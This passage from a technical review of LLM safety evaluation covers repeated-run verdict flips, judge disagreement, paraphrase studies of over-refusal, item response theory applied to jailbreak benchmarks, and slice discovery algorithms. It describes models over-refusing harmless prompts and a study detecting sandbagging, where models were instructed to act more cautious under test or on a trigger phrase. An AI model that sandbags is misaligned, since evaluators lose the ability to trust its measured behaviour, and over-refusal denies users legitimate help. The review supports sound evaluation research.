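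Evaluators can avoid the problem by publishing both the share of prompts that failed at least once and the share that failed every time. In the example, both shares are 3% for the fixed case, while for the random case they are 26% and almost 0%.

### Flips that come from the judge

A verdict can also flip because the judge model labels similar or even identical answers differently. Suppose a model refuses every time, and the judge mislabels 1% of the refusals at random. After 20 runs, 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% of the prompts would show a flip, about the same as Gemma's measured rate.

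Larsen checked for this at temperature 0, where a model often repeats its answer word for word. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 643 prompts, and the judge's labels differed for only one of them. Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 154 prompts, and the labels differed for nine. The judge therefore caused at least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0. The true number may be higher because the check covers only prompts with five identical answers. Larsen couldn't run the check for the other two models. The judge ran at temperature 1, which probably added noise.

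The models' answers can differ at temperature 0 because rounding can vary slightly when a graphics chip processes many prompts together. If two words are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

Different judges disagree much more than one judge does with itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same label to 89.1% of the answers that both judged. Because most answers were refusals, the judges would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. The most common disagreement was over 1,580 answers that Llama labelled as refusals and Claude labelled as partial compliance. Claude labelled 2,915 answers as full compliance, and Llama gave only 1,417 of them the same label. When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the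 flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This filter may also remove answers that really were borderline, so the drop doesn't measure judge noise alone.

Other tests of judges have had mixed results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models repeatedly scored the quality of the same answers to 29 questions, and 44.7% of the variance in scores was noise within a question. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety judge's average score for each model was nearly the same in three rounds of scoring, but an average can stay the same while individual verdicts flip in both directions.

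The wording of the judge's instructions can matter even more. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 versions of the instructions with one judge. The measured rate of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across the models tested, most of the variation came from small changes in phrasing. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the safety policy given to judges without changing its meaning. The rewording flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judges' normal noise.

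Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict removes random noise, but not errors the judge makes every time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. A second judge or a human reviewer would therefore usually add more information than a tenth run of the first judge.

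### Flips in larger models

Larsen's results come only from small models, but large commercial models also flip. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent thousands of prompts to six current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Whenever a model refused a harmless or merely controversial prompt, Jordan sent it the same prompt four more times. Most of these initial refusals were probably over-refusals. In 399 of the 4,518 retested cases (8.8%), the model refused in some of the four new runs but not in others. The number of these mixed cases ranged from nine for GPT-5.6 Sol to 144 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

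The true flip rate is higher, because Jordan's count leaves out prompts that a model refused at first and then answered all four times, as well as prompts that a model answered at first but would sometimes refuse.

Even a perfectly consistent result may hold only for the product tested. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement. Through the developer interface, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in six of 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.1 never refused through the developer interface but refused in all 15 runs on its website. An evaluator who used only the developer interface would have found Claude completely stable and missed its refusals.

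### Rewording instead of repeating

People seldom send the same prompt twice, but many people ask for the same thing in different words. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested 300 requests in three wordings each. Two Claude Sonnet models treated all three wordings alike for 87% to 89% of requests, and GPT-5.2 did so for 75%. With three wordings, a request's refusal rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The design therefore explains why almost no request had a rate between 40% and 60%, which Gondil takes as evidence that models are rarely truly undecided.

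In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025), Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan built a larger dataset, ParaGuard, to study over-refusal. They took 2,000 prompts from three collections of harmless requests that sound risky and generated five rewordings of each. Automatic filters removed rewordings that strayed too far from the original meaning, changed too little or failed a safety check, leaving about 10,000 prompts. They sent these to nine models at temperature 0 and detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "sorry" and "can't".

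Anonto and colleagues use the term semantic confusion for cases where a model refuses one wording of a request and accepts another. To measure it, they find the five accepted prompts closest in meaning to each refused prompt, and give each pair a score:

confusion score = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Drift is the difference between the model's numerical representations of the words in the two prompts. Probability shift is the difference in how likely the model considers each word. Perplexity contrast compares how surprising each prompt is to the model as a whole. They then compute three measures for each model:

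- The confusion index is the average score over all refused prompts and their neighbours.
- The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose own average is at least 0.75.
- The confusion depth is the standard deviation of those averages, which shows how much confusion varies between refused prompts.

| Model | False refusals | Confusion index | Confusion rate | Confusion depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
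| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% | 0.028 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% | 0.030 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 0.715 | 20.7% | 0.040 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% | 0.038 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 0.683 | 2.5% | 0.035 |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same number of prompts, 499 and 500. Judging by the confusion rate, about 204 of Mistral's refusals were severely confused, compared with two of Qwen's. An evaluator who looked only at the false-refusal rate would have missed this difference.

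The contrast is less dramatic than it looks, because the threshold of 0.75 lies just above Mistral's average index and far above Qwen's. This turns a modest difference between the averages into a hundredfold difference in the rate. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.65 would give rates of about 99% for Mistral and 72% for Qwen.

A higher score also probably doesn't mean a worse contradiction. All three parts of the score increase as two prompts become less alike to the model. If a model accepted one prompt and refused a nearly identical one, the score would be close to zero, even though this is the clearest possible contradiction.

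Anonto and colleagues also compared types of rewording for Mistral 7B and concluded that refusals of risky-sounding prompts are more consistent than refusals of safe ones. But among rewordings that kept the meaning and shared few letters with the original, the confusion rate was nearly the same for high-risk prompts (27.8%) and low-risk ones (27.3%). These rates are based on only about 18 and 11 refusals, respectively.

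A simpler measure would be the share of requests that the model refuses in some wordings and answers in others. With six wordings per request, a false-refusal rate of 4.65% could mean that the model refuses every wording of a few requests and answers every wording of the rest, so this share would be zero. If the refusals instead fell on wordings at random, the share would be about a quarter.

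## Statistical models of single test items

Repeating a prompt shows how often one model fails it, but not whether it is also hard for other models. Evaluators can find out by giving many models the same test and comparing their results on each item. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from psychology and educational testing, jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty. In safety research, the test-takers are language models and a safe answer counts as correct.

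### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The two-parameter version of IRT gives the chance that a model answers an item safely:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering safely. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance rises around that point. For a model with an ability of 1, the formula gives these results:

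| Difficulty b | Discrimination a | a(θ − b) | Chance of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 4 | 98% |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 38% |

The last two items are equally difficult, but the third gives more information about a model's ability because it has higher discrimination. If the model's ability were 3 instead of 1, its chance of a safe answer would rise from 12% to 88% on the third item, but only from 38% to 62% on the fourth.

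The evaluator sees only passes and failures, and software searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain them. Because items differ in discrimination, two models with the same score can get different ability estimates. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) warns that readers can easily misinterpret such differences unless evaluators explain that ability under IRT isn't the same as accuracy.

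### Extra difficulty in one language

Zhang and colleagues extended the formula to separate the causes of failure that an attack success rate combines. They replaced θ − b with

(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)

where δ is the model's particular strength or weakness in a language, γ is how hard the language is for models in general, and τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in that language. All three are zero in English, the reference language. The last term, τ, measures differential item functioning (DIF), which means that an item is harder in one language than the model's ability and the general difficulty predict.

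With invented values of θ = 1, b = 0, a = 2 and δ = 0, the chances of a safe answer are:

| Prompt | γ | τ | Chance of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 0 | 0 | 88% |
| In Swahili, no extra difficulty | 0.3 | 0 | 80% |
| In Swahili, extra difficulty | 0.3 | 2 | 7% |

The answers alone can't separate γ from τ, because raising a language's γ by 0.5 and lowering all its τ values by 0.5 would leave every prediction unchanged. Evaluators therefore need anchor items, which are prompts whose difficulty they assume changes between languages only by the general amount γ. Zhang and colleagues chose as anchors the 40 of the 315 MultiJail prompts that behaved most alike in English and the other languages, and held τ close to zero for them.

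For the other prompts, the model used a sparse prior, a starting assumption that most values of τ are near zero but a few may be large. This suits concentrated failures better than a bell-curve prior, which can pull the estimate for a real outlier far towards the average.

The choice of anchors can still go wrong. Zhang and colleagues simulated tests in which they knew which prompts had extra difficulty. When a quarter of the prompts had extra difficulty, similar in size and direction to that in the real data, only 9% of the chosen anchors were bad. But when half of the prompts were harder in the other languages, all by the same amount, 60% were bad, which is worse than choosing at random. A weakness shared by much of the test can therefore be mistaken for the normal difficulty of the language.

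### Models that fail more often in English

The real test covered 16 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, each run with up to four sampling settings, for 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered all 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, which produced 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 judged the answers. Attack success rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%.

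In 22 of the 61 configurations, the attack success rate was highest in English rather than in a low-resource language. These 22 were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. Configurations of the same model behave similarly, so the 22 are not independent cases. When Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration per model, the rate was highest in English for six of 16 models.

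The Grok models had an attack success rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, their safest language. Poor comprehension explains little of this gap. In an audit of Grok's answers in English and three low-resource languages, only 2.2% showed that the model hadn't understood the prompt. After the researchers excluded those answers, the attack success rate was still at least six points higher in English than in any of the other three languages.

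The cause of the reversal is unknown. MultiJail's prompts were originally written in English, so they may work best in English, but this should affect every developer's models, and GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, the same number as on MultiJail, but they included eight GPT configurations and only half of the Grok ones. The weakest language therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

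English had the highest attack success rate overall because of Grok, but 39 of the 61 configurations did worst in a language other than English. Combining all models would have hidden this difference.

### Prompts with large language gaps

Large values of τ were most common in the languages with the least text. Of the 275 non-anchor prompts, 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili had a τ larger than the general language effect, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

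Zhang and colleagues also report that the largest gaps cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons. Among the 100 largest values of τ, the average was 4.02 for theft and 2.17 for discrimination. However, one prompt about hot-wiring a car accounts for seven of the 15 largest values. Without those seven, the average for theft would be about 2.1, slightly lower than for discrimination.

At least part of the hot-wiring gap comes from a translation error, since the Bengali version asks how to heat a car. Answering that question isn't necessarily unsafe, but only 43% of the answers counted as safe.

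Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and found 40 that were poor or unintelligible. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in τ, but six severe mistranslations were among the prompts with the largest gaps, compared with about two expected by chance. One of them turned a question about drugging someone's drink into one about secretly drinking it. The native speakers also examined 30 prompts that had large gaps despite a perfect translation, and saw a possible cultural mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to the FBI or to US Social Security numbers.

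Language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ. The model is therefore more useful for listing individual prompts to check than for finding clusters of failures, where many failing prompts share a property.

Extra difficulty in one language is also common in tests of ability. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted IRT models to the answers of about 100 small open models on two translated tests, MGSM (maths) and Global MMLU (general knowledge). Of the items they checked, 48.3% in MGSM and 31.8% in Global MMLU showed significant DIF relative to English. For Swahili, the share on Global MMLU was 69%.

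Dhar and colleagues also found that an item's discrimination changes far more between languages than its difficulty does. Zhang and colleagues assumed that each prompt has the same discrimination in every language. If safety prompts resemble maths questions in this respect, some of the gaps that Zhang and colleagues attribute to extra difficulty may be due to changes in discrimination.

### Predicting answers the model hasn't seen

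Zhang and colleagues tested their model by hiding some of the results and having it predict them. They scored the predictions by AUC, which here measures how well the predictions separate safe answers from unsafe ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table compares IRT with a simple lookup that predicts each answer from how often the other configurations answered the same prompt safely in the same language.

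| Hidden results | IRT with τ | IRT without τ | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 0.940 | 0.888 | 0.896 |
| All results in one language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| All models from one developer | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 |

The τ terms clearly help to fill in missing results, but they can't help with a new language because there are no data to estimate them from. The lookup can't help there either, so 0.500 is a weak baseline. None of the baselines used the prompt's average safety rate in the other nine languages, which would have been a more demanding comparison. For a new developer's models, the lookup did better than IRT.

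### Why one study finds one dimension and another finds three

The formulas above give each model a single ability, which makes sense only if models that are safer on some items also tend to be safer on the others. Zhang and colleagues checked this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that explain the correlations between results. On MultiJail, a single trait dominated, so configurations that refused one kind of harmful request more often also tended to refuse the others more often. On XSafety, the evidence for a single trait only narrowly passed their threshold.

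Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study with authors from the UK AI Security Institute. They collected answers from 192 models to 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. They then analysed the correlations between the eight abilities for the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

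| Factor | Benchmarks | What the benchmarks reward |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests |
| Refusal strictness, reversed | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | True answers, and refusing harmful requests |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Refusing harmful requests, and handling health questions appropriately |

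The third factor is the least certain. AdvBench consists of blunt requests, so "contextual harm" is an odd name for what it measures. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by string matching, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues themselves regard the existence of at least two abilities as the robust conclusion.

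The two studies disagree less than it seems, because they used different tests. On MultiJail and most of XSafety, a refusal normally counts as safe, so a general willingness to refuse can explain most differences between models. The eight benchmarks also include harmless requests, where refusing is a failure, and factual questions, where refusal is largely irrelevant. The results agree on similar tests. The abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89.

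The studies also differed in their level of analysis and their test-takers. Zhang and colleagues started from answers to single prompts, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' main analysis used one ability per benchmark, so it couldn't show separate traits within a benchmark. With only 16 underlying models, the contrast between Grok and the rest could by itself make one trait look dominant.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) used a third set of tests and got another result. It analysed 100 open models on ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks, and found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning. The bias test BBQ correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and −0.06 with safety, so a low BBQ score may mean that a model reasons badly. Within HarmBench, requests for copyrighted text were much less closely related to the safety dimension than the other requests were. Copyright also had the least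 consistent verdicts of any category in Larsen's test.

Even strong evidence for a single dimension wouldn't rule out a failure cluster. Factor analysis describes how models differ from each other, so prompts that every model fails don't affect the correlations.

### Shorter safety tests

Evaluators can also use IRT to shorten a test by choosing the items that say the most about a model's ability. With the two-parameter formula, the information from an item is

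a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the model's chance of a safe answer. For an item with a discrimination of 2, the information is 1.00 if P is 50% but only 0.08 if P is 98%. A fixed short test contains items that are informative for many models. An adaptive test estimates the model's ability after every answer and then picks the most informative remaining item.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each factor. For models not used to select the items, these tests estimated refusal strictness with a typical error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for 25 random items. For contextual harm, the two errors were almost the same (0.065 and 0.067). On several single benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, however, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

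*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports similar successes and some failures. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 ranked models in almost the same order as the full test, with a rank correlation of 0.91. On HarmBench, randomly chosen items worked as well as adaptively chosen ones. On SafetyBench, which had results from only 29 models, about 556 random items reached a correlation of 0.90, while the adaptive test had not reached it after 3,000 items.

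These studies measure how well a short test reproduces the full test's scores or rankings, not whether it finds the same weaknesses. AIR-Bench 2024 covers 314 categories of risk, so a six-item test can include at most six of them, even if it ranks the models well.

### Failures that disappear from the analysis

IRT can't estimate a useful difficulty for an item that every model fails, because any very high value fits the results equally well. The item also doesn't help distinguish between models. Researchers therefore usually remove such items before fitting the IRT model, along with those that every model passes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 items that had no variation or no valid answers.

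Suppose 40 models take a test with 2,000 prompts, and all of them fail all 50 prompts in one language. If the evaluator removes those 50 prompts, every model has 50 fewer failures, so the ranking doesn't change. The shorter test is perfect by the usual measure, which is how well it preserves the ranking, but it can no longer detect the worst weakness of all 40 models.

Evaluators can easily avoid this by listing the items they remove. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) started with 20,986 items and removed the 1,685 on which all the generative models gave the same answer. Every model got most of these right, and many of those were about safety. Land and Bikel examined the rest separately, because the answer key may be wrong when no model's answer matches it.

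A shortened test can also miss a weakness unique to one model. If 191 models pass a prompt and one fails it, the prompt stays in the data, but IRT rates it as easy for most models. It provides little information, so a short test will probably leave it out. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that difficulty and discrimination describe items only in relation to the models tested. A test shortened using today's models may therefore omit prompts that a future model fails.

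Like average scores, ability estimates can hide differences between models. Among the 134 models in the eight-benchmark study, 41 pairs were so close in ability that a 40-item test couldn't distinguish them on any benchmark. Yet the typical pair had different results on 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total.

Ai2 points out that someone could also misuse item statistics by removing the most informative safety items so that an unsafe model passes. It published its method anyway because similar tools already exist.

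### Flagging odd response patterns

Person-fit statistics use IRT to look for models whose failures fall on unexpected items. A common one, l_z, compares how likely a model's answers are with how likely they should be for a model of that ability:

l_z = (log-likelihood of the answers − expected log-likelihood) / standard deviation

Suppose a test has 100 easy items and 100 hard items, all with the same discrimination. A model of a certain ability has a 98% chance of answering each easy item safely and a 50% chance for each hard one. A typical model of that ability fails two easy items and 50 hard ones, which gives an l_z of 0. Another model fails ten easy items and 42 hard ones. It also has 52 failures in total, so it has the same ability, but its l_z is −5.7.

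Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used l_z to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately behaves differently when tested. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible during a HarmBench test, either on every item, only in the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or lower, a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary models.

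| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Items with the trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Every item | 11 of 31 (35%) |

A model that is cautious on every item is harder to detect because it looks safer overall. A second check, which compares a model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate, caught 84% of those runs. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of the runs in all three conditions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that a model trained to deceive evaluators might be harder to catch than one that follows an instruction.

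The high detection rate for the weakest category shows that l_z can detect a change in one part of a test, which is encouraging for the search for failure clusters. But the study tested only unexpected safety, not unexpected failures. The statistic also gives only one number per model, so the evaluator still has to find out what the unexpected items have in common. Small clusters are easy to miss. In the 200-item example, a model that fails three easy items instead of two has an l_z of −0.71, which is not low enough to flag.

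### Many items and few models

Tests for people usually have thousands of test-takers, but the eight-benchmark study had to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of each of about 5,000 items from at most 192 answers per item. If only three models fail an item, the estimates for that item depend almost entirely on those three.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to study this problem. The researchers took item values and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial results under three common IRT models. Because they knew the true values, they could check how well four estimation methods recovered them in 18,000 conditions.

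No method worked well in every case. Traditional methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle them, but sometimes gave unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few AI models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Abilities in AI tests often don't follow one, since models may form separate groups of strong and weak performers.

The choice of software also affects the accuracy of the estimates. In simulations for *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), py-irt, a popular program that uses a fast approximation called variational inference, was much less accurate than the other methods. Dhar and colleagues used py-irt for their simplest model, but a second method gave closely matching estimates. Zhang and colleagues also used variational inference, though not necessarily with py-irt.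 When they split their data in half, the two sets of estimates for τ had a correlation of 0.90, which suggests that random noise wasn't a major problem, but this check can't detect an error that affects both halves.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dealt with the shortage of models by using regularisation, which pulls extreme estimates towards more typical values. This matters most for discrimination. Without it, if an item happens to separate the stronger models perfectly from the weaker ones, its estimated discrimination grows indefinitely, and item selection for a short test will then favour it.

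They checked the results by splitting the models into two random halves and estimating the item values separately in each. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half should also discriminate well in the other. The table shows how much of their estimated discrimination remained.

| Benchmark | Without regularisation | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

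Even with regularisation, the best-looking items lost a quarter to a third of their apparent discrimination. This is the winner's curse again.

Testing more versions of the same models may add little information about how abilities vary. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 99.7% of the variance in ability was between the 16 models rather than between settings of the same model, so the 61 configurations count as only about 16 independent test-takers for this purpose. Land and Bikel reduced this problem by excluding models whose results were too similar to another's, which left 114 models.

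They also measured how the number of models affects IRT's ability to find items with a wrong answer key. Such items stand out because stronger models "fail" them more often than weaker ones. Of the 100 most suspicious items, 98% were mislabelled when all 114 models were included, compared with 97% for 57 models, 85% for 15 and 71% for seven. A language model helped to decide which labels were wrong, so these figures are approximate.

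An evaluator can apply the same check to a suspected failure cluster before attributing it to the model. All of these methods require every model's result on every item, which published averages don't provide. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* that a rigorous science of AI evaluation depends on such data.

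## Algorithms that search for failing groups

Slice discovery algorithms take a dataset and a model's result on each item, and return groups of similar items on which the model does badly. Researchers developed most of these algorithms for image classifiers, so most of the evidence about them comes from images rather than chatbots.

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Turn each input into an embedding, a list of numbers computed by a neural network. Inputs with similar content get similar numbers.
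2. Group the items using both their embeddings and the model's errors.
3. Rank the groups, for example by failure rate.
4. Describe in words what the items in each top group share.

The second step needs information about both similarity and errors. Grouping by similarity alone produces topics, most of which the model may handle well, while using only the errors leaves the evaluator with the same unsorted list of failures as before.

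### Searches over labelled attributes

If the data already have labels, an algorithm can search those directly, without using embeddings. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced a tool called Slice Finder, which treats every combination of attribute values, such as "country = Germany and gender = male", as a possible slice. Each combination already describes its group, so nobody has to work out what the group's members have in common.

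Slice Finder compares the average loss inside a slice with the average loss on all other items. It reports the slice only if the difference is statistically significant and also large, as measured by the effect size:

effect size = √2 × (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

In case B, where a model fails 80% of the prompts in one language and 2.05% of all other prompts, the effect size is √2 × 0.7795 / √(0.160 + 0.020) ≈ 2.6. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 1.3 is very large.

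The effect size also depends on who is outside the slice. Chung and colleagues tested a program that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average loss was 0.45 for people in professional occupations and 0.41 for men, yet the effect size was larger for men (0.28 versus 0.18). Men were compared with women, whose average loss was only 0.22, while professionals were compared with everyone else, whose average loss was about 0.33.

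The number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 yes-or-no properties, there are 40 slices with one condition, 760 with two and 9,120 with three. Slice Finder tries short descriptions first and limits false alarms with alpha-investing, which adjusts the significance threshold as the search goes on. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) finds the highest-scoring combinations exactly, even in datasets with many attributes. It also starts with single conditions and then combines them (*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, 2025). If a slice has too few items, every narrower slice inside it does too, so the algorithm can skip them. *HiBug2* (2025) prunes its tree of attribute combinations in a similar way.

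These searches can only use recorded properties. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) looked at 20 popular text projects on a platform for sharing evaluations. Developers had divided their data by 17 kinds of property, almost all of them existing labels or simple calculations such as text length.

Yang and colleagues built SemSlicer, a tool that uses a language model to label every item according to a criterion the user writes. For the criterion "Muslim", a keyword search finds only comments that contain "Muslim" or "Islam". SemSlicer also returned a comment about Turkey's ruling party. Whether that comment is about Muslims is debatable, so evaluators should check such labels before relying on them. The user still has to think of the criterion.

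### Domino's mixture model

Domino (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) finds groups without slice labels. For photographs, it computes embeddings with CLIP, a network that was trained on 400 million captioned images and represents pictures and phrases as vectors in the same space. Domino then fits an "error-aware mixture model."

The mixture model assumes that every item belongs to one of several hidden groups. Each group j has a share of the data, a centre and spread among the embeddings, a mix of correct labels and a mix of predictions. For item i, let z be the embedding, y the correct label and ŷ the tested model's prediction. The algorithm looks for the groups that maximise

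Σᵢ log Σⱼ [ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ ]

It does this by estimating how likely each item is to belong to each group, then adjusting the groups to fit their likely members. It repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing much.

The exponent γ sets how much errors count compared with similarity. Suppose a program misses a collapsed lung on an X-ray, and the X-ray could belong to either of two equally large groups of collapsed lungs. Its embedding is 50 times as likely in group A as in group B. The program wrongly predicts "healthy" for 40% of group A and 80% of group B. With γ = 1, the odds are

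50 × (0.4 / 0.8) = 25 to 1 for group A

With γ = 10, they are

50 × (0.4 / 0.8)¹⁰ ≈ 1 to 20

so the X-ray goes to group B, with other cases that the program misses. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10. They advise lowering it if the groups seem incoherent and raising it if the model doesn't do badly on them. They also considered adding the loss to each embedding as one extra number, but found that this often failed, probably because the many other numbers drowned it out.

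Domino fits 25 groups and keeps those in which the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of correct labels. If all the X-rays in a group show collapsed lungs and the program classifies 80% of them as healthy, the difference is |0.8 − 0| + |0.2 − 1| = 1.6, out of a maximum of 2. This ranking can miss groups in which opposite errors cancel out. If half the X-rays in a group show collapsed lungs, half show healthy ones and the program misclassifies them all, both mixes are 50/50 and the difference is 0. Domino makes such groups less likely by starting the search from groups that each consist almost entirely of one type of error or one type of correct answer.

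Domino describes a group by averaging the group's embeddings and subtracting the average for its most common class. It then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the closest match.

### Tests on planted slices

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so Eyuboglu and colleagues deliberately created some. They built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each one, they trained a model on data that made it do badly on a chosen group, then checked whether an algorithm could find that group.

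They planted three kinds of weakness. In 202 settings, the group was rare in the training data. In 706, the model could learn a shortcut, as some programs do when they use chest drains to detect collapsed lungs. In the other 327, many training labels for the group were wrong.

Domino recovered the planted slice in 36% of the settings, and no earlier method exceeded 23%. For photographs, its top-ranked description was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of weakness.

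For one kind of failure, shortcuts in photographs, the much simpler method of sorting items by correct label and prediction beat the mixture model. This makes sense because when a model relies heavily on one shortcut, most errors of a given type come from the same group. Evaluators should therefore try the simple sort first.

The 36% may understate how useful Domino is, since a trained model can have real weaknesses that nobody planted, and the test counts finding one as a miss. But the planted slices all came from labels in the datasets, so they may be easier to find or name than the failures that matter in practice. *GH-ESD* (2025) criticises existing tests for relying on artificial shortcuts and offers slices that experts marked in the real failures of programs that locate objects in images. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give developers a false sense of security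 about slices it doesn't find.

### Compactness and concepts

Domino's groups can still be hard to interpret, partly because the algorithm doesn't directly measure whether a group is coherent. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of coherence that needs no group labels. The method links each item to the items with the closest embeddings. A group's manifold compactness is the number of links between its members divided by the number of members.

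Ordinary variance, which measures how far items lie from their average, can be misleading. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, blond men had a higher variance than blond people in general, although they are the more specific group. Compactness rose every time Yu and colleagues narrowed a group.

Their algorithm, MCSD, gives each item a weight w between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ

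where l is the loss on an item, q is 1 if item j is one of item i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much coherence counts. The weights can't add up to more than a fixed share of the dataset. With λ = 0.2, an item with a loss of 0.6 and three links to the slice adds 0.6 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.2, so the algorithm prefers it to an isolated item with a loss of 1.

Yu and colleagues compared MCSD with three other methods on 886 of the planted-slice settings. The table shows the average percentage of the top ten items in the discovered slice that belonged to the planted slice.

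| Method | Shortcut | Rare group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD also had the highest compactness, but that is weaker evidence because compactness is part of what it maximises. It needs only one loss per item, so it could work directly on the pass-or-fail verdicts of a safety test.

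Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) change the description step in *CB-SLICE*. They argue that an outside model such as CLIP can describe what a group of pictures looks like, but not why the tested model failed on them. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts such as "medium size" or "lake" and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. If the answer is wrong, researchers can change one concept at a time and see how the answer changes.

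CB-SLICE uses this to pick the concepts that most affect the wrong answers, then groups the errors by the model's scores for those concepts. It describes each group by the concepts that most determine which items belong to it. On four datasets with two known slices each, an average of 83% to 100% of the top ten items came from the right slice when the researchers trained both parts of the model together. Domino averaged 41% to 86% on the same models.

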